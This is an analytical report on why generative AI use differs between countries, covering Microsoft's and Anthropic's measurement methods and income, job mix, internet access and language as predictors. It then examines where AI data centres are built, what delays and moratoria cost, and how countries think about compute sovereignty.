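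GAO found that FHWA counts the chargers it has paid for but has not fully defined goals for improving access to them. Usage alone would be a misleading goal because it would favour city sites that private investors already want over stations on empty roads, which drivers seldom need but would not travel without.

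## How AI use differs between countries, and what predicts it

AI use differs widely between countries, even though anyone with a phone and an internet connection can start using a model within minutes. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 59 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) used generative AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 5 per cent in Cambodia. The paper describes the method behind Microsoft's AI use share. Nobody can count AI users directly in every country, so every ranking relies on assumptions about people who cannot be observed.

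### How Microsoft and others measure use

Microsoft starts with people whose Windows computers send it usage data. It works out what share of them visit any of 19 AI products, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, after leaving out anyone with less than 90 minutes of usage in a month. It multiplies that share by a score between 0.1 and 1 for how common computers are in the country. The result, *d*, is the estimated share of working-age people who use AI on a computer. Multiplying *d* by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic gives a matching share for phones, *m*. Then:

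AI use share = *d* + *m* − *dm*

Suppose 40 per cent of Windows users in a country use AI, its computer score is 0.5, and mobile and desktop traffic are equal. Both *d* and *m* are then 20 per cent, and the AI use share is 20 + 20 − 4 = 36 per cent.

The estimate that 4 per cent of people use AI on both devices assumes that someone who uses it on a computer is no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone, which is implausible. If exactly the same people did both, that share would be 20 per cent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect it to cause only a slight overestimate of total users. The phone figure is also indirect, since it assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide the rest of their browsing. This assumption matters most in poorer countries, where many people have only a phone.

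In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, few people agree to share their data, so Microsoft combines the country's own figure with the world average. If people there opt in at half the average rate, the two figures get equal weight. A European country with heavy AI use but a low opt-in rate will therefore appear closer to the world average than it is.

The data are thinnest for Russia, Iran, China and much of Africa. The list of 19 products leaves out Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. Countries with too little traffic get a regional average, so Burundi, Ethiopia, Somalia, Tanzania and four of their neighbours are all listed at an AI use share of 6.37 per cent and cannot be compared with one another.

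Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark scores 2.1, so its use per working-age person is about twice the overall average. Unlike Microsoft's share, this index gives heavy users more weight. But it covers only Claude, which is especially popular for coding. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations on Claude's website and app in November 2025.

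The two companies' measures can give different impressions of the same region. The UAE has the highest AI use share in the world, but *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) found in Anthropic's data that Gulf states use Claude less than their wealth would predict.

Surveys can cover every product and device, but they depend on what people remember and what they count as AI. Comparable surveys are also scarce outside the United States. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* instead uses web traffic data from the analytics company Similarweb. Traffic measures visits, so a few heavy users can distort the figure for a small country. Misra and colleagues point out that a World Bank ranking by ChatGPT traffic per internet user put Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis at the top.

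### The latest figures

Microsoft's estimates have risen in every period since it began publishing them. The table combines Microsoft's reports with press accounts of the September 2026 edition. "Global North" broadly means rich countries and "Global South" the rest.

| AI use share | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
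| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | about 19% | 22.5% | 24.7% |

Press reports differ on the UAE's latest figure. IT之家 gives 70.1 per cent, while the Emirati newspaper البيان, in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) give 73.3 per cent. The lower number is almost certainly Microsoft's figure for the previous quarter, which was also 70.1 per cent. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the UAE is extending its lead over Singapore, which fits only the higher number. At 73.3 per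 cent the lead would have grown from 6.7 to 9 points, while at 70.1 per cent it would have shrunk.

### Income

National income is the best-established predictor of AI use. Anthropic estimates that 1 per cent more GDP per head goes with about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per head. This elasticity implies:

relative use = (relative income)^0.7

A country with a quarter of another's income would have about 38 per cent of its Claude use per head (0.25^0.7 ≈ 0.38), and a country with a tenth of the income would have about 20 per cent. Use therefore falls more slowly than income, and the country with a quarter of the income would use about one and a half times as much Claude per dollar of income.

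Microsoft's data show a similar pattern. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings by GDP per head and by AI use share. Their method creates part of that correlation, because they multiply their estimate of AI use by a score for computer ownership, which depends on income. Anthropic's index has no such term, so it is better evidence that richer countries use more AI.

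Income predicts AI use less well among rich countries. Most of them had AI use shares between 25 and 45 per cent in early 2025, with no clear relation to wealth. Denmark's GDP per head is about twice Spain's, yet its share was 27 per cent and Spain's was 40 per cent.

Strauss objects that a single global elasticity hides differences between groups of countries. Using Anthropic's published data, Strauss divided 114 countries into three equal groups by income and estimated the elasticity in each. The last column applies each estimate to two countries, one with a quarter of the other's income.

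| Group | Elasticity | Use in the poorer country, relative to the richer |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.76 | 35% |
| Middle income | 0.44 | 54% |
| High income | 0.63 | 42% |
| All countries | 0.69 | 38% |

The middle group runs from South Africa to Poland, which has about four times South Africa's GDP per working-age person. Income makes less difference to Claude use within this group, but the elasticity is still 0.44, so Strauss's description of the simple story as breaking down for middle-income countries is too strong.

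A lower elasticity cannot establish Strauss's further conclusion that middle-income countries are adopting AI beyond what their wealth predicts. It measures how much use rises with income within the group, not whether the group as a whole uses more than expected. Strauss also overstates the group's importance by calling it home to much of the world's population, since India and Indonesia fall into the low-income group and China is missing from the data.

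The objection is more convincing as a reason to doubt the estimate's precision. Anthropic gives a range of 0.61 to 0.77 for its elasticity. When Strauss allowed the relationship to differ between groups, the range widened to 0.33 to 0.74. That range still includes 0.7, but at its lower end a country with a quarter of another's income would have 63 per cent of its AI use.

Strauss suggests that schooling, English, infrastructure and regulation explain much of the variation in use that income doesn't, and cites Israel, which uses about three times as much Claude as its income predicts. This is a reasonable guess, but outliers like Israel show only that something besides income matters. Strauss is also right that none of these estimates can settle whether AI will widen gaps in living standards, because they don't measure how much a country gains from using it.

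### Office work

One reason richer countries use more AI may be that more of their people do the kind of work it can help with. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, examined this in 141 countries. They started from scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI, meaning how much of its work current systems could speed up or take over. They then averaged the scores, weighting each occupation by its share of a country's jobs:

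national exposure = sum of (share of jobs × exposure score)

Suppose office jobs have an exposure score of 0.5 and farm jobs 0.1. A country with 60 per cent office workers and 40 per cent farmers has an average exposure of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. A country with 10 per cent office workers and 90 per cent farmers has 0.14. Actual exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. Office and other knowledge work makes up 61 per cent of jobs in the United States, 14 per cent in India and 5 per cent in Mozambique.

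National exposure alone explains 77 per cent of the variation between countries in Claude use, 81 per cent in OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use, and 61 per cent in Microsoft's AI use share. But a country's white-collar share of employment and its income per head together predict use just as well, and when Murugan and colleagues added exposure to these two measures, the predictions barely improved.

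A country's mix of jobs may still matter. White-collar share is itself a measure of that mix, and with income it explains 93 per cent of the variation in exposure, so the detailed scores can add very little. White-collar share and income also rise together, which makes it hard to tell from comparing countries whether people use AI because they work in offices or because they can afford computers and good connections.

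The exposure scores don't reflect differences in how the same job is done from country to country. Researchers built them from workers' and experts' ratings of tasks in Polish jobs. Murugan and colleagues give each occupation the same score everywhere, so a bookkeeper with a computer and one with a paper ledger count as equally exposed.

American states provide a cleaner comparison than countries because they share a language, a currency and most of their laws. Anthropic found that income predicts Claude use less clearly between states than between countries, and the mix of jobs matters more. A state with a 1 per cent larger share of workers in computing and mathematics has about 0.36 per cent more Claude use per head, and this share alone explains nearly two-thirds of the variation between states. The link is probably stronger for Claude than for other AI products because Claude is popular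 with programmers. But use is also higher in states with more artists, designers and journalists, and lower in states with more transport workers.

Coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in the poorest countries than anywhere else, while personal use is most common in rich countries. Anthropic suggests that the first users in a poor country are students and technical specialists, and that casual users follow later.

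### Density, state capacity and veto points

No published study appears to directly test whether population density or state capacity predicts AI use. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak institutions among the barriers to AI adoption, along with poor electricity, connectivity and skills, but does not separate their effects.

The table below roughly compares eight countries. Government effectiveness is the World Bank's perception-based score, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. These scores, the densities and the 2023 incomes are approximate. The AI use shares for all eight countries are from the first half of 2025.

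| Country | People per km² | Government effectiveness | GDP per head | AI use share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 150 | 1.3 | $50,000 | 59% |
| Singapore | 8,300 | 2.3 | $85,000 | 59% |
| Norway | 15 | 1.9 | $88,000 | 45% |
| United States | 37 | 1.2 | $83,000 | 26% |
| South Korea | 530 | 1.4 | $33,000 | 26% |
| Japan | 340 | 1.6 | $34,000 | 17% |
| India | 490 | 0.4 | $2,500 | 14% |
| Bangladesh | 1,200 | −0.7 | $2,600 | 6% |

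The rank correlation with AI use is about −0.3 for density, 0.6 for government effectiveness and 0.8 for income. With only eight countries, a correlation below about 0.74 could easily arise by chance. The correlation with government effectiveness also depends almost entirely on India and Bangladesh, which are much poorer than the rest. Without them, it falls to about 0.1, and the correlation with income falls to about 0.5. The table therefore cannot establish that effective government raises AI use, though it is enough to reject any simple rule that denser countries use more AI.

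Comparing countries with similar incomes helps separate the effect of population density from that of wealth. Australia and the Netherlands have almost identical GDP per head, but Australia has 3 people per square kilometre and the Netherlands has more than 500. In early 2025, the share of people using AI was 34.5 per cent in Australia and 36.3 per cent in the Netherlands. Nearly everyone in both countries is already online, so density makes little difference to who can use AI.

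In poorer countries, density could still matter through its effect on internet access. Misra and colleagues argue that access is the main barrier there. Among countries with enough data for a separate estimate, they took the 15 with the lowest internet use and divided the share of each country's people who used AI by the share who were online. On average, 23 per cent of internet users in these countries used AI, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. In Zambia the figure was 34 per cent, although only 12 per cent of all working-age Zambians used AI.

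That evidence is weaker than it looks. Where few people are online, they tend to be richer and better educated than those who will come online later, as Misra and colleagues partly acknowledge. Microsoft's method may also overstate use in such places, because its score for computer ownership cannot fall below 0.1, however rare computers are, and dividing by a small online population magnifies any error. For example, in Burundi, which the 15-country comparison excludes, combining the regional average with the country's very low internet use implies that 55 per cent of people online use AI, a higher rate than in Norway.

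Microsoft's later figures suggest that internet access explains about half of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. In early 2026, about 31 per cent of internet users in the Global North used AI, compared with 23 per cent in the South. If the South had the same share of people online as the North, and the newcomers used AI as much as current internet users do, its overall rate of AI use would rise from 15 to 21 per cent. That would close a little under half of the 12-point gap. The newcomers would probably use AI less, so this estimate may be too high.

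Similarly, India and Bangladesh have nearly the same income per head, but India's AI use share is more than twice as high. According to the figures behind Microsoft's estimates, about 71 per cent of Indians are online, compared with 45 per cent of Bangladeshis. Indians who are online are also about 1.4 times as likely to use AI as Bangladeshis who are online. Bangladesh is more densely populated, so sparse settlement cannot explain its lower share. India's higher score for government effectiveness fits the state capacity explanation, but its larger software industry and wider use of English could also explain the gap.

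Microsoft attributes the leading countries' success to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use of AI. It bases this explanation on the leaders alone, but a fair test would also include countries that made similar efforts and got less use. Denmark has one of the world's most digital governments, yet it ranked 22nd for AI use in early 2026, well behind Spain and France. Its low ranking may partly reflect how Microsoft adjusts for people who do not share their data. The UAE's lead may owe as much to its unusual population as to government policy, since nearly nine-tenths of its residents are foreign citizens and English is a common working language.

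The number of actors who can veto a government's policies has no clear relationship with AI use either. The UAE and Singapore, where governments face few constraints, have the highest shares, but Ireland, France and Norway come next, and all three have competitive elections and independent courts. A government's power to keep a service out seems to matter more than the number of vetoes. ChatGPT is not available in China, where AI use was about 8 per cent before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular free model in January 2025. Chinese use then rose to 20 per cent within months, while American use stayed at about 25 per cent. Microsoft's Chinese data are incomplete, but the size of the jump suggests that many people had wanted a good AI model and had no easy way to use one.

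### Language

Japan has a rich economy, an effective government and excellent internet access, but its AI use share is below the average for the Global North. Language is one likely reason, since early AI models worked much better in English. On a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5, OpenAI's main model in early 2023, answered 70 per cent of questions correctly in English and about 50 per cent in Japanese. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 89 per cent in English and 80 per cent in Japanese. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese (87 per cent) than in English (85 per cent).

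AI models made similar progress in Korean. GPT-3.5 scored 16 points on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100, according to Microsoft figures reported by the technology site The Decoder. By the second quarter of 2026, South Korea had climbed from 25th to 12th in Microsoft's ranking.

If AI models' better language skills caused these gains, use should have grown more in Japan and South Korea than in English-speaking countries, because models were already fluent in English. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, use grew by 43 per cent in South Korea and 34 per cent in Japan, compared with 19 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in Britain. It grew by about 17 per cent in Germany and Italy, whose languages AI models handled well from an early stage. This pattern fits the language explanation, but Taiwan fits it less well,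 because use there grew by only 21 per cent although models also improved in Chinese.

The timing of South Korea's surge matches improvements in Korean only loosely, since the largest improvement came with GPT-4o in May 2024, more than a year before the surge. Microsoft also gives other reasons for the surge, including $1.2 billion of public spending on AI education and a craze in April 2025 for turning photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The craze brought millions of Koreans to ChatGPT for the first time, and better Korean may have encouraged them to keep using it. These explanations are hard to separate because they overlap in time.

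Language also doesn't fully explain Japan's low AI use. Japan's AI use share was still 8 percentage points below America's in mid-2026, almost a year after GPT-5 had become as capable in Japanese as in English. People may take time to notice that a tool has improved, or they may have fewer reasons to use it in Japanese workplaces.

The effect of language support is harder to assess for smaller languages. AI use has grown quickly in Thailand, Mongolia, Laos and Turkey, and Microsoft associates Asia's growth with better support for local languages. But the multilingual test it cites covers 14 languages, none of them Thai, Mongolian, Lao or Turkish. These countries also started from low levels, so a small rise in users looks large as a percentage. Thailand's share was still only 13.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to RYT9.

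### Whether the gaps are closing

Microsoft says that the gap in AI use between the Global North and South is widening, and in percentage points it grew from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. The South's AI use share barely changed as a proportion of the North's, however, going from 57 per cent to 56 per cent over the same period. Both shares grew by about a quarter, which added more percentage points in the North because its share was larger to begin with.

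Similarly, Anthropic found no evidence that, between August and November 2025, countries with low Claude use were catching up or countries with high use were pulling away.

The gap in percentage points can widen whether poorer countries are just adopting AI later or will always use it less, and one year of data is not enough to tell which is happening. If two groups follow the same S-shaped curve a few years apart, the gap between them grows until the leader is past the steepest part, then shrinks. At the past year's pace, the South would reach the North's early 2025 level in about two more years, which would put it roughly three years behind. That delay is very short compared with those for electricity or telephones. But the South's curve could also flatten at a lower level, as the curves for many older technologies did.

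American states do seem to be converging. Anthropic measured inequality in Claude use between them with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every state uses Claude equally per head. It fell from 0.37 to 0.32 between August and November 2025. Anthropic also fitted a simple model in which each state's usage index moves towards 1, the level at which its share of use matches its share of population:

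index this quarter = (index last quarter)^*β*

The smaller *β* is, the faster states converge. Anthropic's basic estimate is about 0.77. At that value, a state's index would fall from 2 to 1.7 after one quarter, 1.3 after a year and 1.1 after two years. At a *β* of 0.99, which Anthropic takes as typical of important twentieth-century technologies, the same state's index would still be 1.4 after 17 years.

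Anthropic estimates from a single three-month change that states could reach equal use in two to five years, but says its data cannot rule out a much slower pace. Random error would also exaggerate the convergence, because a state whose use Anthropic happened to overstate in August would tend to fall back in November. Random error is less likely to explain the drop in the Gini coefficient, because error of the same size in both months would not reduce it.

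AI use is converging faster between US states than between countries, as one would expect if income, internet access and language were the main obstacles. These differ far less between Mississippi and Massachusetts than between Bangladesh and Norway. WIPO's evidence that mobile coverage has converged between countries offers limited reassurance about AI, because coverage removes only one of these obstacles.

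## Where data centres are built, and whether it matters to users

Data centres are concentrated in far fewer countries than AI users. The United States held about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 per cent, yet people in Ireland, France and Spain are more likely to use AI than Americans. So a country can have many users without many data centres. It is less clear whether a country can safely rely on other countries' data centres for everything it wants from AI.

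### Where the capacity is

Microsoft estimated in 2025 that the United States and China together had 86 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. The more recent shares above come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It puts China's share at 14 per cent, which brings the two countries' total to about 89 per cent. Microsoft's figure covers data centres in general, while the Carnegie figures cover only those with advanced AI chips, so the difference between the two totals does not show a trend.

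AI data centres look more evenly spread across countries when we count sites instead of computing power. Zoe Jay Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu examined nine large cloud companies and found AI chips in 132 clusters of data centres across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The European Union had 27 of these clusters, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that one site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined.

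The American lead will probably last for some years. In October 2026, companies were building 181 data centres in the United States and planning another 539 (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*).

### What a data centre needs

A 100-megawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes. The largest planned sites need a gigawatt or more, the output of a typical nuclear power station. A developer also needs land, a grid connection, cooling, permits and tens of thousands of chips.

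Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of the upfront cost of a data centre and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labour gives a country little advantage. Climate also makes little difference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a hot climate adds $60 million to a data centre's lifetime costs compared with Finland's climate, which is well under 1 per cent of the data centre's value. Different places run short of different inputs.

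| Place | Main constraint |
|---|---|
| United States | Grid connections and, increasingly, local permission |
| China | Advanced chips |
| Gulf states | Total electricity supply, war risk and American permission to buy chips |
| Germany, Britain and South Korea | Grid connections |
| India | Long-distance power lines |

China has plenty of land and power, and generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. But Carnegie estimates that its production of AI chips will reach only 1 to 2 per cent of the American level in 2026. American export rules also restrict what it can buy.

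### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They add up its expected cash flows over twelve years, then add a value for the business that remains at the end. In simplified form:

value = sum of (cash flow in year *t* / 1.06^*t*) + (8 × average annual operating earnings) / 1.06^12

The cash flows depend on the cost of building, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes. Revenue comes from renting out chips, initially at $10 an hour each, which are in use 70 per cent of the time. The owner replaces the chips every four years. The 6 per cent discount rate reflects what large technology companies pay for capital. The estimate for each country is the average of two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts with gas generators on site.

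The American data centre is worth about $10 billion. The model then gives the loss from changing one input at a time.

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

The cost of electricity matters less than people often assume because it is small compared with the revenue from the chips. At $80 per megawatt-hour, using 100 megawatts all year costs about $70 million, while the model's initial revenue is more than $2 billion a year.

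The cost of delay is close to simple arithmetic. If the same $10 billion arrives a year later, its value today falls by:

$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $566 million

The cost of the delay depends heavily on the discount rate. It is $385 million at 4 per cent, which is less than the loss from doubled electricity prices, and about $909 million at 10 per cent. The delay also costs more if the chips have already arrived, since a year in a warehouse wastes a quarter of their four-year life, or if it lets a rival release a better model first.

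The comparison between countries is less certain than the cost of delay, because the comparison relies on estimates of how long a typical project takes to start running.

| Country | Months to first operation | People per km² (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 150 |
| United States | 24 | 37 |
| Britain | 34 | 285 |
| South Korea | 40 | 530 |
| Germany | 42 | 240 |

The authors call these estimates subjective, and have moderate-to-low confidence in all of them except the American one. They measure from when a company announces a project, which it usually does only once it has a permit. The estimates therefore leave out most of the time a developer spends looking for land and persuading a council, as well as any projects the council rejects. A data centre in Mumbai took the company Colt six years from buying the land, whereas the paper's appendix gives about three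 and a half years for a Colt project in the same city. The model is thus a better guide to the effect of grid delays than to the effect of project vetoes.

It also assumes that a chip earns the same revenue everywhere. In the paper's check of rental prices for an older generation of chips, prices in most countries were within 10 per cent of one another, but South Korea's were 23 per cent higher. The paper also reports that 5 per cent more revenue adds 8.5 per cent to a data centre's value. If South Korean prices stayed that high, the extra revenue would far outweigh the country's 16-month disadvantage against the United States.

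Governments can also use money to make up for delays. India offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday that could be worth more than $500 million to a 100-megawatt site, about as much as a year's head start. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider this a bad deal for taxpayers, because faster approval might attract the same investment at less public cost.

### Waiting for power

New power stations must queue to connect to the grid. In the United States the average wait rose from less than two years in 2000–2007 to five years in 2023. The queue affects data centres indirectly, because a grid operator that cannot add supply will hesitate to promise electricity to a large new customer. Equipment is also scarce. In North America a large transformer takes more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five, compared with one year before the pandemic.

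In Britain, some projects to add power to the grid have faced waits of ten years or more. In South Korea, a power line from the east coast to the Seoul region, originally due in 2019, is eight years behind schedule.

It is hard to tell from the length of these waits alone who is responsible for them. Some of the delay comes from project vetoes, since a power line that has to cross hundreds of properties needs the same series of approvals as a railway. But much of it comes from how grid operators manage the queue. Developers often request power at several sites while planning to build at one, and people in the industry told Carnegie that about two-thirds of requests disappear once applicants have to pay. Texas connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country, partly because it lets new power stations start before the surrounding grid upgrades are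 complete. In return, those stations must cut their output when the lines are full.

Many American developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, usually from gas. The Carnegie estimates are 18 months for an American project with its own power and 30 months for one that waits for a grid connection. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying and was running 13 to 16 months after work began. But on-site power usually costs more than grid power, and one leading manufacturer has sold all the turbines it can make through 2028.

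Data centres can outgrow a small country's grid, as they have in Ireland. They used about 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015, and most of them are around Dublin. From about 2022 the grid operator effectively stopped offering new connections there. The main reason was a shortage of grid capacity, not objections from neighbours. In December 2025 the energy regulator set terms for new connections. A data centre must provide generation or storage that can match its demand, and must eventually cover 80 per cent of its annual use with new Irish renewable power.

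Governments that control their utilities can give data centres priority. Officials in the UAE can direct state-owned power companies to do so, and China's government can override local opposition and speed up permits. Yet the UAE's average is only two months faster than the American one, and the Abilene project was faster than both. Electricity supply and the risk of war also limit the Gulf's advantage. Its states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total, and in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In the Carnegie model, a long war that delayed projects by a year and raised building and insurance costs would move the UAE from first place to sixth.

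### Local moratoria and cancelled projects

American towns and counties have passed more than 300 moratoria, or temporary bans, on new data centres. They passed 173 in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. Voters also favoured tighter control in 46 of the 47 local measures on data centres decided in 2026 by the day after the November elections, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

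Estimates of how much local opposition has hurt the industry are hard to reconcile. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that cancellations then doubled, halting an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter. But Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by bans at 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. Davis and Olson cite a forecast of more than 50 gigawatts for that year, which would make the share smaller.

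Part of the explanation is that the figures measure different things. Opponents can defeat a project without a ban, through a planning vote or a lawsuit, and the dollar totals include plans that might have failed anyway. Many bans also cover places where nobody had proposed to build. Data Center Watch (2026), which produced the $68 billion estimate, reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that governments increasingly impose restrictions before a project arrives.

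Developers can also go elsewhere. A railway needs every property along its route, but a data centre needs only one site. If a developer considers ten counties, and each has just a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is:

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

A veto that could stop a railway may therefore only move a data centre to the next county. Developers can relocate this way as long as counties decide independently, but a statewide rule can block all ten sites at once. New York's pause on environmental permits for large data centres has delayed nearly a gigawatt of capacity. In Texas, an audit the governor ordered is adding months to projects that need a grid connection.

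The capacity that opens in 2027 will also not show the full effect of the moratoria. A typical American project takes about two years from approval to operation, so a wave of bans in mid-2026 would have most of its effect from 2028. Nearly half of the capacity forecast for 2027 was already at an advanced stage of construction in October 2026.

### Bills, water, noise and emissions

Data centres could in theory raise other people's electricity bills, as opponents fear, or lower them. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so the fixed cost is $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 million. If it needs no new equipment, the fixed cost falls to $83 per megawatt-hour. If it needs new lines and power stations costing $400 million a year, and all customers share that cost, the figure rises to $117.

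The evidence on whether data centres raise other customers' electricity bills is mixed. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew more. But most of that period came before the AI boom, when many grids had spare capacity. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern grid run by PJM, customers paid $14.7 billion to reserve power plant capacity for 2025–26, and an independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to data centres. Concern about higher bills is therefore reasonable where supply is tight, and governments can reduce the problem by making data centres pay for the equipment they need.

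Water is a smaller problem nationally than many opponents believe. American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, according to the same laboratory, well below 1 per cent of national consumption. The power stations that supplied them used about twelve times as much. The local effect can still be serious, because a single site may draw heavily on a dry town's supply. Closed cooling systems save water but usually use more electricity.

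The evidence on noise consists mainly of residents' complaints and measurements at individual sites. Cooling fans and gas turbines can run day and night, and their steady hum may disturb people even when it is within legal limits. Sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it is about 18 decibels quieter at 1.6 kilometres than at 200 metres.

Emissions are easiest to document where a site burns its own fuel. A gas plant that Google is building for a data centre in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. Gas turbines also release nitrogen oxides, which harm people nearby. Slow grid connections push developers towards on-site gas, so connecting sites faster could also reduce pollution.

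### Why empty land can help

Connecting homes to the grid is expensive where people live far apart, but a line to a data centre serves a single customer that can use as much power as a city. If a remote site needed 50 kilometres of high-voltage line at $2 million per kilometre, the line would cost $100 million, about 1 per cent of the data centre's value in the Carnegie model. It would pay for itself if the remote site let the owner start ten weeks sooner.

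Sparsely populated areas also have fewer neighbours to hear the fans or object to the building. The United States has a large advantage because a developer can choose among thousands of counties under one national government. Crowded Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and power, and many developers built across the border in Malaysia instead.

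The three slowest countries in the Carnegie timelines are the three most densely populated of the five, but five countries are too few to establish a pattern, particularly when the timelines are so uncertain. Empty land is also of little use without electricity. Chad has plenty of space, but a developer there would have to build the power supply as well. Landowners can also object to the power lines that a remote data centre needs.

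### Using models from abroad

For most people, the distance to a data centre makes no noticeable difference. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 5,000 kilometres away takes at least 50 milliseconds. Real networks are slower, but a model often takes several seconds to write its answer. Delay matters more for live translation, industrial robots and driverless cars. Even these may need only a data centre in the region, since a distance of 1,000 kilometres adds about 10 milliseconds.

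Local data centres are also unlikely to make AI much cheaper. Rental prices for chips already differ little between most of the countries compared in the Carnegie paper, and a small country that builds slowly could end up with higher costs. In poor countries, the bigger problem is that the same price takes a larger share of people's income.

Many rich countries have managed without local AI data centres. A 2023 study covered in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* found AI chips from six major cloud companies in only 17 of the OECD's 38 member countries. People in the other 21 could still use ChatGPT.

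Data laws can make local computing necessary even when the technology does not. Some governments require hospitals, banks or public bodies to keep sensitive data within the country, so a model that reads the data may have to run there too. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. Some countries go further and demand full operational control or majority local ownership of cloud services. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* argues that a country doesn't need this much control over its cloud to have sovereign AI.

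### Three levels of compute sovereignty

The strongest reason to want domestic data centres is that a foreign government or company could cut off access to those abroad. Governments often call protection against this "compute sovereignty". *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu) separates it into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

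A country that does well on one level can do badly on the next. Of the 33 countries with AI chips in the public cloud, only the United States, China and a few European countries also have domestic companies running them, though the count excludes small local providers. At the third level, chip supply, nearly every country depends on Nvidia, an American company whose chips are mostly made in Taiwan.

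*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines the second level in more detail. It uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value, and the American share of the rest was 75 per cent. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024 and cover China poorly. The operator's nationality matters because a government can often give orders to its own companies wherever they operate. American law, for instance, can require an American cloud company to hand over data that it stores abroad.

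Hosting a data centre still gives a government some power that remote access does not. The government can tax the data centre, inspect it and set conditions for its owner, who cannot easily move a building that has already cost billions. But the host country also has to supply the electricity, water and land that the data centre needs. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), which studies the Global South, treats computing as the part of sovereign AI with the heaviest physical footprint.

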